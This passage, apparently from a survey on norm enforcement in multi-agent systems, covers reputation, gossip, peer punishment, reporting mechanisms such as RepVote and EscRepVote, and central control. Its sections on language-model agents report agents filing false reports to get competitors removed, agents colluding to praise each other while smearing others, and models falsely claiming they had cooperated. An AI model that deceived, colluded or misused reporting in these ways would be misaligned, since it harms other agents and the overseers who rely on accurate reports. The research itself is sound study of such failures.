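Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, repeated these experiments but had agents act one at a time in random order, instead of all at once, which had let several attack the same victim. The types finished in the same order as before, but reputation helped the norm followers less. Their own experience raised their strength only from 2,800 to 2,870. With gossip they reached 3,880, still below the cheaters' 4,317, and the gap was almost twice as large as in 1998. Gossip again left the population's average strength unchanged, at about 4,100.

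Hales then gave every agent a permanent, visible group label, like a colour. Norm followers no longer kept records on individuals. If one member of a group robbed them, they treated the whole group as cheaters, including members that nobody had met yet. Five attacks can expose all 25 cheaters if they make up five groups with no other members, and one attack is enough if they make up a single group.

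The table shows the results with gossip.

| Groups | Cheaters' strength | Norm followers' strength | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (individual reputations) | 4,317 | 3,880 | 4,379 |
| 10 groups, types mixed at random | 4,286 | 3,820 | 5,244 |
| 10 groups, each of a single type | 3,906 | 4,370 | 4,333 |
| 2 groups, each of a single type | 3,730 | 4,559 | 4,337 |
| 2 groups, after one agent from each changed places | 4,146 | 3,993 | 5,227 |

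Norm followers outperformed cheaters only when every group consisted of a single type. Swapping one agent from each of the two groups was enough to remove this advantage. The strengths in the last row are close because the norm had collapsed and nearly everyone was behaving like a strategic agent. In Hales's version, a purely strategic population made 5,120 attacks, about as many as in that row.

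The collapse happens because agents treat retaliation as new evidence of cheating. Suppose the only cheater in a group of reds robs an honest blue agent. The blue agent now regards all reds as cheaters and robs the next red it finds eating, which is honest. That red agent concludes that all blues are cheaters, and both agents pass on their conclusions. Since no group can clear its name in this model, every group eventually has a bad reputation. Hales also tried unequal numbers of norm followers and cheaters with ten single-type groups. The norm followers' advantage grew when they were in the majority, but they lost to the cheaters when they were in the minority.

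For software agents, an obvious group label is the model they run on. This label would be informative, since the models in Vaid's experiments differed widely in how often they cheated. But agents on the same model can behave differently because their owners give them different instructions. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, all ten agents ran on the same model, so if reputations had been attached to models, the other nine would have suffered for Anchor's crimes.

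### False reports and disagreement

In the experiments described so far, gossip was always true. Conte and Paolucci later added mistakes and bluffing, as Squazzoni explains. In this version, norm followers also kept a list of agents they believed to be respectful. An agent that refrained from attacking could get onto this list, even a cheater that had held back for its own reasons. When neighbours disagreed about someone, the listener believed one of them at random, and it sometimes made errors when copying a list.

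Cheaters gained a considerable advantage from undeserved good reputations, while norm followers suffered little harm from undeserved bad ones. Giardini and colleagues report that bluffing and over-optimistic errors cancelled out the benefit of reputation once they spread. Conte and Paolucci concluded that agents should pass on bad news even when it is uncertain, but good news only when it is certain.

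This advice seems risky outside the food world. In the food world, a norm follower with an undeserved bad reputation loses some food to other norm followers. A seller with such a reputation may lose all its customers, and its competitors have a reason to spread false accusations. Hales's results also show that wrongful retaliation can spread until the norm collapses.

Honest agents can disagree too, because they have seen different things. Suppose agent A refuses to help agent B because it knows that B is a cheater. Agent C, which thinks well of B, considers the refusal unjustified and lowers its opinion of A. Theorists identified eight rules for judging others, known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same information. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that these rules can become unstable when observers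 have different information.

Gossip can bring agents' opinions of each other closer together, but Wu (2026) warns in *Gossip Agents* that a population can agree on a wrong assessment. Wu studied agents that learn by trial and error and average their opinions of others with those of nearby agents. The distance over which they shared opinions affected how much they cooperated. In a game where apples stop growing back if agents strip an area bare, sharing opinions led to larger harvests and less conflict. However, Wu made each agent's reward depend directly on its own reputation, so the agents did not have to learn that a good reputation is useful.

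Agents in the food world also lose nothing by gossiping. When agents do lose something by reporting, they have a reason to leave it to others. In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, Santos finds that only two norms can sustain cooperation in that case, and both require agents to anticipate whether the other side will report.

### New names and polite ratings

Agents in the food world keep one identity for life. In systems where agents can change names, cheaters can get a fresh start each time if newcomers are presumed innocent. Distrusting all newcomers would remove this advantage but also penalize honest ones. A group label that is hard to change, such as a verified owner, would help, although all of that owner's agents would then share one reputation.

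The opposite problem arises when an owner replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the name. Other agents will trust the name until enough of them have had bad experiences.

Ratings in online marketplaces are also too generous. Giardini and colleagues explain that most feedback on eBay is positive, and they call the result a "courtesy" equilibrium. Sellers with bad ratings leave, at least until they change their identity. The remaining sellers all have good ratings, which fall only slowly, so even a good seller may be tempted to sell something defective. Users can also earn good feedback as buyers and then use it as sellers.

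Several remedies address these problems:

- **Short memory.** Dellarocas suggested in 2003 that eBay delete all feedback on a seller except the latest. An old reputation then gives little cover to a seller that starts cheating. The drawback is that a single unfair rating counts for everything until the next one arrives.
- **Private ratings.** In a system by Regan and Cohen, buyers exchange ratings among themselves and do not show them to sellers, which makes it harder for a seller to influence its own score.
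- **Unattributed reports.** Giardini and colleagues describe a simulated industrial district in which firms told each other about suppliers, sometimes falsely. At the same rate of false reports, product quality was higher when reports did not name their source. Firms could not retaliate against an informer they could not identify, but for the same reason they could not punish a liar.
- **Rating the informers.** A system called Repage keeps separate evaluations of an agent as a seller and as a source of information.

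A buyer using Repage might hear from an unfamiliar informer that a certain seller is very good. The buyer asks six other agents about the informer, and three recommend it while three don't. Because the answers are evenly split, the buyer makes a small, low-risk purchase, which turns out well. It now thinks better of the seller, the informer and the three agents that recommended the informer, and worse of the other three. Lying thus damages the liar's reputation if somebody checks. A patient liar could still report accurately on small matters and save a false report for an important sale.

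### Reputation among language-model agents

The food world's agents record a cheater because a programmer wrote that rule. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) leaves such judgements to language models. It introduces a system called RepuNet and tests it with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some instructed to be prosocial and others self-interested. After each encounter, an agent describes the other's reputation and its own in words and gives each a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner and whether to gossip about it to a third agent.

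Ren and colleagues used three situations. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents chose whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that benefits everyone. In the third, an investor gave money to a partner, who could share the proceeds as agreed or keep more. The table shows cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
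|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations, but with gossip | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With RepuNet, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut ties with agents that had bad reputations. Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points, whereas it was decisive in the food world. This is probably because agents in RepuNet can choose their partners and avoid a cheater after one bad experience, while agents on the food world's grid have to interact with whoever is in the next cell.

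It is less clear why recording reputations had such a large effect. The threat of losing partners may have kept agents honest, but RepuNet also required each agent to write about its own reputation after every encounter, and this reminder alone may have made the model cooperate more. Comparing the four versions does not distinguish between these explanations.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. If language models are biased towards praise, their reputation systems may produce overly kind ratings, as eBay's did. However, 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so much of the praise may have been deserved.

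Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip among agents that could not rely on their own experience with a partner. In their donation game, a donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger amount *b*. The two never meet again, but the donor becomes a recipient in the next round, with another partner. After each decision, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones. The instructions told every agent to pursue its own long-term gain.

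Suppose all donors help only recipients that have never refused to help. A donor that helps loses *c* now and gains *b* in the next round. If it values a unit in the next round at *γ* times a unit now, helping is worthwhile when *γb* ≥ *c*. For example, if the donor loses 1 by helping and the recipient gains 4, the donor must value the next round at least a quarter as much as this one. The argument holds only if recipients report truthfully and the game has no known last round. Refusing every time is also stable, because an agent gains nothing from a good reputation if other agents ignore reputations.

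Zhu and colleagues compared cooperation with and without gossip in a version of the game with no known end, over five runs per model.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

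The last three averages are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. Even so, gossip made a large difference for every model, including several that never cooperated without it. This fits the idea of a calculating agent that behaves well when others will hear about it. When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip. Some of the chat models kept helping, although it no longer benefited them. The chat models mostly made neutral comments about agents that had refused to help, while the reasoning models criticised those agents.

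Zhu and colleagues then added agents that tried to exploit the system. One agent always refused to help and never sent messages, and the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two. The ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted those that didn't fit. When donors could report on themselves, the weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed they had, which reduced their own earnings in the long run.

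The form of the messages also affected cooperation. Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a single digit, 1 or 0, like the cheater flag in the food world. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models did worse than with full messages even when 1 was defined as good. Unlike a single digit, a sentence can give the donor's reason for refusing, such as that the recipient was a known cheater.

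These agents had advantages that an open system may not offer. Every message reached the whole population, and at most two agents conspired to lie. An attacker that can register hundreds of agents could outnumber the honest witnesses, and an agent that has met few others has little experience of its own to check messages against.

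## Punishment and reporting by peers

Gossip harms an offender only if other agents choose to avoid the offender. Agents can also punish an offender themselves or report it to someone who can, but this takes effort, which second-order free riders leave to others. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated what happens to a norm when agents must make this effort to enforce it.

### Axelrod's norms game

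Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and described its rules in full. Twenty agents play in rounds, and each agent gets one chance per round to defect. Each time, the program draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1, the chance that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S* before deciding whether to defect.

| Event | Agent's payoff |
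|---|---|
| It defects | 3 |
| Another agent defects | −1 |
| Another agent punishes it for defecting | −9 |
| It punishes a defector | −2 |

An agent's strategy consists of two traits, each with a value from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. Boldness is the value of *S* below which the agent defects, so an agent with a boldness of 3/7 defects whenever *S* is below 43%. Vengefulness is the probability that the agent punishes a defection it has seen.

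After four rounds, the program replaces the population with a new generation. Agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional random mutations change the traits. One can also read this as imitation, in which agents copy strategies that have done well.

Punishment tends to disappear in this game. Suppose all the agents always defect and only one of them punishes. It sees half of the 19 other defections on average, so it loses 19 units per round by punishing and gains only 3 by defecting. Its punishment takes an average of 4.5 units from each of the others, so it falls 14.5 units further behind them every round. If only one agent defects, a punisher does better than the defector but worse than agents that saw the defection and did nothing. Vengefulness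 therefore declines, which makes boldness safer.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

### Punishing agents that do not punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm. If an agent sees another defect and doesn't punish it, each of the remaining 18 agents notices this with the same probability *S*. Each agent that notices can give up 2 units to take 9 from the lenient agent. Vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment, so an agent that tends to punish defectors also tends to punish leniency.

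In a fully vengeful population, an agent that ignores a defection saves 2 units but loses 162 × *S* on average, so punishing is better whenever *S* is above about 1.2%. The norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo found the same result after 100 generations, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed here too, whatever the initial conditions. It collapsed because metanorms make defection so rare that agents get almost no opportunity to enforce them. A defector gains 3 while each of the others loses 1, which puts it 4 ahead of them. If all 19 others punish every defection they see, the defector loses 171 × *S* on average and each punisher loses 2 × *S*, so the defector loses 169 × *S* more than each punisher. Defecting is therefore an advantage only when *S* is below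 4/169, or about 2.4%.

When agents defect only when they are this unlikely to be seen, the defections that others do see have an average *S* of about 1.6%. An agent expects to lose about 2.6 units if it ignores one of these defections and 2 units if it punishes it. If boldness falls slightly further, ignoring defections becomes the better choice. Vengefulness then declines, so agents also punish leniency less, which makes leniency even safer.

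In the simulation, boldness is either zero or at least 1/7, so there are long periods when nobody defects. Vengefulness then has no effect on anyone's payoff and drifts at random. By the time a bold mutant appears, there may be too few punishers left to stop it.

| Settings | Result with metanorms |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's, after 100 generations | Norm almost always in place |
| Axelrod's, after up to a million generations | Norm usually collapses |
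| A tenth of the mutation rate | Norm collapses much sooner and rarely recovers |
| Punishment for leniency a tenth as severe and as costly | Norm collapses quickly |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Norm collapses quickly and almost certainly |
| Defection brings 10 instead of 3 | Norm in place in almost all runs |

The same calculation explains the last row, which seems paradoxical. With a gain of 10, defecting is an advantage up to an *S* of 11/169, or 6.5%. Agents defect more often and less secretly, so the expected loss from ignoring an observed defection rises from 2.6 units to about 7. Regular violations therefore keep enforcement worthwhile, and an operator might get a similar effect by planting occasional violations and checking who reports them.

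Galan and Izquierdo answer the objection that no real society stays the same for a million generations by arguing that short runs can only show that metanorms delay a collapse, not that they prevent it. Several of their other changes also reverse Axelrod's result quickly. They consider milder punishment for leniency more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who didn't complain about the lateness. In Axelrod's version, a lenient agent could in theory lose 3,078 units in a single round, whereas a defection gains an agent 3.

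The assumption that one trait governs both kinds of punishment is harder to justify for software agents. If the traits were separate, Galan and Izquierdo expect agents that obey the norm but don't enforce it to take over. In an open system, any owner could build such an agent. Warnakulasuriya (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, describes indirect reciprocity as another way to implement a metanorm. Agents respond to an offender based on its reputation, so no agent has to make a short-term sacrifice to punish it.

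### Metanorms among language-model agents

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's game that added discussion of who deserves punishment. Each agent earned about 50 points by taking a test honestly, or about 30 more by cheating. The program then announced the scores and who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, each agent could, on its turn, give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompts assigned each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness, such as 5 out of 7.

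Agents punished often only when both traits were high. Horiguchi and colleagues ran this combination ten times, with very different results:

- In two runs, nobody punished anyone, because the agents kept each other in check.
- In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat, and a second cheat retaliated. The agents' messages showed that cheats were protecting each other to raise their own scores.
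- In two more, almost everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished themselves. The others considered it disruptive to punish something that everyone was doing.

Horiguchi and colleagues call the last pattern a metanorm, meaning a norm about punishment. Unlike Axelrod's metanorm, which strengthens enforcement, this one protects violators from it. Anagnou and Salge note that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so an operator who gives agents the means to punish can't assume they will use it to support the operator's rules.

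These results come from only a few runs with one early model, and the prompts told the agents how vengeful to be. The outcome also depended on which characters were present at the start. In a further experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues described each agent's personality in about ten words and let the highest scorers reproduce, with GPT-4 rephrasing the descriptions. Cheating stayed common in one of five trials, and the cheats soon disappeared in two others.

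Teo tested punishment in a public goods game and found that it did not increase cooperation among language-model agents of any size. In some models, the agents that contributed most also received the most punishment. People sometimes punish cooperators too, often in revenge for earlier punishment, but revenge does not explain Teo's results. The pattern already appeared in the first round, and the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted the punishment it gave in the next.

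Language-model agents may not think of peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that the system or an overseer would impose. They never proposed that members should give something up to punish each other. Yet *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Ungar and Guntuku, 2026), which collected human judgements of 450 stories about norm violations, warns that models tend to overestimate how much people punish and underestimate how much they tolerate.

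### Reports that remove a competitor

If agents don't want to punish each other, a platform can do it for them and ask them only to report violations. Reporting takes almost no effort, which solves much of the free-rider problem but also makes false reports easy. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated environments where a report could lead to an agent's removal, after which the agent earned nothing.

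- **Social media.** Each of 16 to 64 agents advertises a product. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms, based on Meta's advertising rules, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Pairs of agents answer the same question, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms, based on OpenAI's policies, cover harmful content, privacy and accuracy.
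- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The stock grows back, but the fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 fish are left. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

Each run lasted 15 rounds, and half of the agents were non-compliant. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of the non-compliant agents on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the three environments. They gave the others increasingly explicit prompts, from an instruction to win at all costs to one to misuse reports. They gave the compliant agents either matching training on good advice and secure code or a friendly prompt. All the agents ran on a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters.

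At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The agents trained on bad advice broke the norms much more often than compliant agents, although their instructions told them to follow the norms. On social media and in the chatbot contest, they also filed many false reports, which nobody had trained them to do, and some wrote in their reasoning that reports were a way to eliminate competitors. In both environments, the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

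The same agents reported mostly real violations when they fished. Ye and Steinhardt argue that this is because removing any rival helps an advertiser or a chatbot, whereas fishers benefit most from removing those who take too much. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Agents based on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training. The number of competitors did not clearly affect the rate of false reports. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had really broken a norm, and its judgments matched those of a more expensive judge for 81–89% of agents. When the two differed, GPT-5 mini had usually missed a violation, so some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt count as false may have been justified.

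### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** has a small language model examine what the accused agent did in the last three rounds. The platform removes the agent only if the checker finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** adds a penalty for false reports. If the checker rejects a report, the platform removes the agent that filed it.
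- **RepVote** gives more weight to reports from agents whose earlier reports were valid.
- **EscRepVote** does the same but makes each false report count more than the one before.

In RepVote, an agent's reputation as a reporter is

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has upheld and *f* the number it has rejected. A new agent starts with 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. When that score reaches 2/3, the checker examines the accused, the platform updates the reputations of everyone who contributed a report, and the score returns to zero. A report by a single new agent is therefore enough to start a check, while one by an agent with a worse record is not.

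EscRepVote replaces *f* with a penalty that grows with every false report:

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Ye and Steinhardt set the penalty factor *k* to 3. The table shows an agent that files one valid report and then two false ones.

| Reports so far | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 (0.67) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| One valid | 3/4 (0.75) | 3/4 (0.75) |
| One valid, one false | 3/5 (0.60) | 3/7 (0.43) |
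| One valid, two false | 1/2 (0.50) | 3/13 (0.23) |

Under RepVote, the agent has a reputation of 1/2 and can still start a check if one other agent with the same record supports it. Under EscRepVote, its reputation is 3/13 and it needs two such supporters. To get back to 2/3, it must file 3 more valid reports under RepVote or 17 more under EscRepVote.

The growing penalty defends against agents that use valid reports to restore their reputation and then file more false ones. Suppose an agent wants to file 300 reports without its reputation ever falling below 2/3. Under RepVote, up to 100 of them can be false. If every false report counted three times but the penalty did not grow, up to 42 could be false. Under EscRepVote, whose penalty grows, at most 9 can be false.

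### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt tested each mechanism in 12 settings, which combine the three environments with the four kinds of non-compliant agent. Their score compares the share of violators that a mechanism removes during a run with the share of innocent agents it removes. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Settings where it came first | Settings where it came second | Lowest score |
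|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 7 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and was a close third in the other. In eight of them, it also used less computation for checks than Checked did, because reports from unreliable agents often didn't trigger a check.

Backfire came first more often, always where the prompts hinted at or openly demanded the misuse of reports. Agents that constantly file false reports soon remove themselves under this rule. But Backfire did worse than random removal in the chatbot contest with agents trained on bad advice. Compliant agents sometimes make mistakes and the small checker sometimes rejects valid reports, and Backfire punishes both as severely as deliberate abuse. EscRepVote reduces an agent's influence for a false report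 but never removes the agent for it. It is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of agents will join.

The exact ranking of the mechanisms is less certain than the general pattern. Each result is an average over eight random seeds. EscRepVote with the usual penalty factor of 3 scored 2.76 in one setting, but 3.40 in the same setting in a separate four-seed comparison of penalty factors. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between mechanisms. In the separate comparison, a factor of 3 was best in six of nine settings, and a factor of 1 was never best.

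Real populations will also differ from the simulated ones. Few will have equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant agents. An agent with a ruined reputation could also return under a new name with a score of 2/3, high enough for it to start a check alone. Ye and Steinhardt's analysis of restored credit covers only one reporter at a time, not groups that coordinate their reports. Agents could also try to deceive the checker, which had only 0.6 billion parameters.

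### Evidence, false accusations and honest mistakes

A penalty for false reports can also deter honest ones. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered goods. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. In one version, victims could complain to a court that checked a public record of trades. Filing a complaint took 1 unit from the victim. If the court upheld the complaint, the victim received 3 units and the cheat lost 5. If the court rejected it, the victim lost another 2.

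With these amounts, complaining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. A genuine victim should have been almost certain to win, since the record showed who had delivered, and would have gained 2 units. But the agents filed few complaints, which Ng and Shen attribute to the fee and the risk of a fine. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 852 units each in the market with the court, compared with 1,209 in a market where agents could only talk to each other. They earned only 685 in a market where agents could give up 1 unit to take 3 from anyone. The markets with the court and with these deductions were already behind the talk-only market in the first 50 rounds, before Ng and Shen added agents programmed to cheat. They ran each version only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

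EscRepVote avoids this problem because agents give up nothing in advance to file a report. The only penalty for a rejected report is that the reporter's later reports carry less weight. This deters false accusations by agents that want to keep their influence over enforcement, but not by an agent that plans to leave after making one.

Retaliation can also discourage reports. Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied a simulated town where, in ten runs in which a proven report led to a sanction, criminals committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them. Agents in those runs had to go to a police station to file a report, and they reported only 16% of crimes when proof was uncertain and 4% when it was certain. Agents on Ye and Steinhardt's platform, like those in the simulated industrial district with unattributed reports, did not learn who had reported them, so they could not point out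 that an accuser was a rival.

Evidence works best for norms about conduct that others can observe, so peer reports can enforce a rule against failing to deliver much more easily than a rule against bad faith. Ng and Shen also tested agents that spread accusations in private messages. Honest agents mostly ignored accusations about invented trades, which they could check against the public record. They found it harder to dismiss a message that cited a real trade and added that the partner was secretly giving its best offers to someone else. Combined with offers designed to waste honest agents' goods and attention, such messages reduced trade between honest agents by 28.5% over 50 rounds.

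Even with good evidence, honest agents will sometimes be wrong, and EscRepVote penalizes their mistakes more heavily than the 15-round experiments suggest. Suppose 5% of a careful agent's reports turn out to be false. After 100 reports, its reputation is 0.68, slightly above that of a newcomer. After 200 it is 0.54, and it keeps falling towards zero, because the penalty for each mistake grows while the credit for each valid report stays the same. The most active honest reporters would lose their influence first. A long-running platform could prevent this by letting old mistakes expire. For doubtful cases, Ye and Steinhardt suggest milder sanctions than removal, such as a temporary suspension or reduced visibility, which would do less harm to an innocent agent.

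## How much central control social order needs

In Ye and Steinhardt's system, agents only report violations, while a platform checks the reports and removes offenders. Other systems give agents a larger or smaller share of this work. Castelfranchi's 2000 paper on engineering social order counts any stable structure in a society as social order, whether the agents reproduce it through their own actions or some of them organise it deliberately.

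A bakery can illustrate the range. Customers may spread out over the day without anyone planning it, because each avoids the hours when the shop was full last time. When they queue, they object to anyone who pushes in, which is informal control by peers. Before Christmas the shop may employ a guard to hand out numbers, which is formal control by an official. The queue lasts only as long as people keep restoring it, and it soon disappears if nobody objects to the first few who push in.

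Order in this sense need not be good. Suppose fishers sell their catch through an online auction, where the price of each box falls until a buyer's agent accepts it. The buyers could agree to take turns, let the price fall very low each time, and punish anyone who bids early. This arrangement might be stable for years, but the fishers would earn less.

Castelfranchi observed that computer scientists mostly tried to secure order with rigid rules, restrictive infrastructure and security devices, but he considered total technical control an illusion. He expected decentralised control by the agents themselves to be one of the most effective approaches, though he wanted designers to use the other approaches too. The auction gives one reason to agree with him, since its software can reject a bid but cannot stop buyers from making a private agreement elsewhere.

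One argument for central control is that some violations are too harmful to allow even once. If a faulty agent can empty its owner's bank account, other agents' disapproval comes too late. The argument is convincing for acts that have to pass through a program the operator controls, such as bank transfers. Central control doesn't help with acts the program can't detect or the designer didn't foresee.

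### Laws fixed in advance

A designer can settle some rules before any agent starts. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a Stanford project to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, programmed by different members of the department. A central controller might receive too many requests to resolve conflicts between robots, and robots that negotiated with each other instead might have to do so at every step. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a restriction a social law.

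They work out two sets of traffic laws for robots on an *n* by *n* grid. The first is for robots that cannot sense each other. All of them move constantly, in the same direction, along one closed path that passes through every cell. The robots never collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it.

The second set requires robots to sense others in neighbouring cells. It lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid, gives priority at most junctions to the robot that arrived first, and adds detailed rules for the blocks between the lanes. A trip that a robot could make in *t* steps if it were alone on the grid can be made in about *t* + 2*n* steps under these rules. On a large grid, a trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long as it would without other robots. Much of this delay is a compulsory wait, which the designer can drop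 if robots lose little time restarting after a stop. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that fast acceleration may be more useful to such robots than sophisticated communication.

The two sets illustrate a trade-off. A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer routes to choose from. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, like finding a norm-aware agent's best set of plans. However, the designer has to find a law only once unless the system changes.

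All their guarantees assume that every robot obeys. One robot that drives the wrong way down a lane can cause a collision, and the scheme has no way to detect or penalise the violation. Social laws therefore need enforcement in an open system, as do Rosenschein and Genesereth's binding deals.

### Preventing violations and reacting to them

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, compare two ways to implement a norm. The operator can regiment it, which makes violations impossible, or enforce it by reacting to violations. Enforcement needs further norms. In their example, Spain's transplant organisation may not use racial data when it allocates organs. A check norm requires inspectors to carry out random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires them to fine a hospital that breaks the rule.

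Inspectors can also neglect their duty, so these additional norms need enforcement too. Grossi and colleagues express this in a formula:

Implement(*S*) = Enforce(*S* without the norms in *S* that are regimented).

*S* is a set of norms, and Enforce adds norms about checks and reactions to whatever norms remain. Somebody must then implement the resulting set of norms in turn. The process ends when all remaining norms are regimented, or when the operator accepts that violations at the last level go unpunished, as with the rulings of a supreme court.

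They use chess to show that the choice affects more than the number of violations:

- An electronic board accepts only legal moves, so the players can do nothing except play chess.
- With a referee that notices and penalises every illegal move, a player can still make one on purpose, for example to distract the opponent.
- A human referee can miss an illegal move, so a tournament may need a committee to correct the referee. But a player who could have cheated and did not can now earn the opponent's trust.

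A regimented norm gives agents no chance to show that they are trustworthy, which matters if they will later meet where nobody can prevent cheating. Grossi and colleagues also cite Castelfranchi's argument that violations can be useful to a society as a whole, and they object that regimentation can slow down simple activities. For example, a postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by having the courier wait while each recipient opens the parcel, but few people would want that.

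They expect most institutions to regiment a small number of norms and enforce the rest. For software, they think one level of enforcement is enough, because the operator programs the enforcing agents and can assume they do their job. They acknowledge that this would change if an institution hired outside agents as enforcers. A language model acting as an inspector is an intermediate case, because the operator chooses it and writes its instructions but cannot be sure how it will apply them.

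The operator also has to find sanctions that work on software. Grossi and colleagues describe two kinds. The operator can limit what an agent can do later, for example by banning it, or act in the agent's name, for example by paying a fine from the agent's deposit. They dismiss probation because most agents would not understand it as a warning. A language-model agent can read a warning but may not remember it in its next session.

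### Institutions that check every message

An electronic institution is a software environment in which agents interact only through messages that the institution's rules allow. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built AMELI, a platform that can run any electronic institution a designer specifies. Each agent has a "governor", a program that filters the agent's messages. In the fish auction, a governor would block a bid for a box not yet on sale. It could also keep a buyer from leaving before paying.

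The governors share the work of checking, but they depend on central programs that track the institution's state, such as which box is on sale. Grossi and colleagues regard AMELI as complete regimentation. It gives agents a protected environment, but the designer has to specify every permitted move in advance. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) object that most existing institutions restrict behaviour this way and so severely limit agents' autonomy. One of AMELI's developers co-wrote the paper.

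### Contracts with agreed penalties

An operator can let agents set their own rules instead of imposing the same rules on all of them. In the 2001 volume, Dellarocas proposed open systems in which agents negotiate contracts that set out what they can expect of each other and what happens if something goes wrong.

Suppose a buyer promises to pay a boat by noon. Payment in the evening would cost the boat €6, so the buyer agrees to pay that amount as a penalty if it is late. A buyer that can earn €15 by using the money in the afternoon pays late and is still €9 better off after the penalty, while the boat loses nothing. A buyer that would earn only €4 pays on time. With this penalty, a buyer pays late only when the delay is worth more to it than it costs the boat, whereas a regimented deadline would prevent every late payment.

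The two sides of a contract may not know the right penalty in advance. Lopes Cardoso (2010) studied contracts in which the system adapts the sanctions to deter breaches, and found less need for them among agents concerned about others. A contract also protects only the agents that sign it. For example, the buyers who take turns to keep fish prices low could write their scheme into a contract, with penalties for bidding early.

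### The five methods in one auction

Suppose the fish auction has three rules. A buyer must not bid more than it can pay, must pay by the end of the day, and must not agree with rivals to hold back bids. The table shows how each method could deal with the risk that a buyer does not pay.

| Method | Use in the auction | What somebody must observe | Main cost | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
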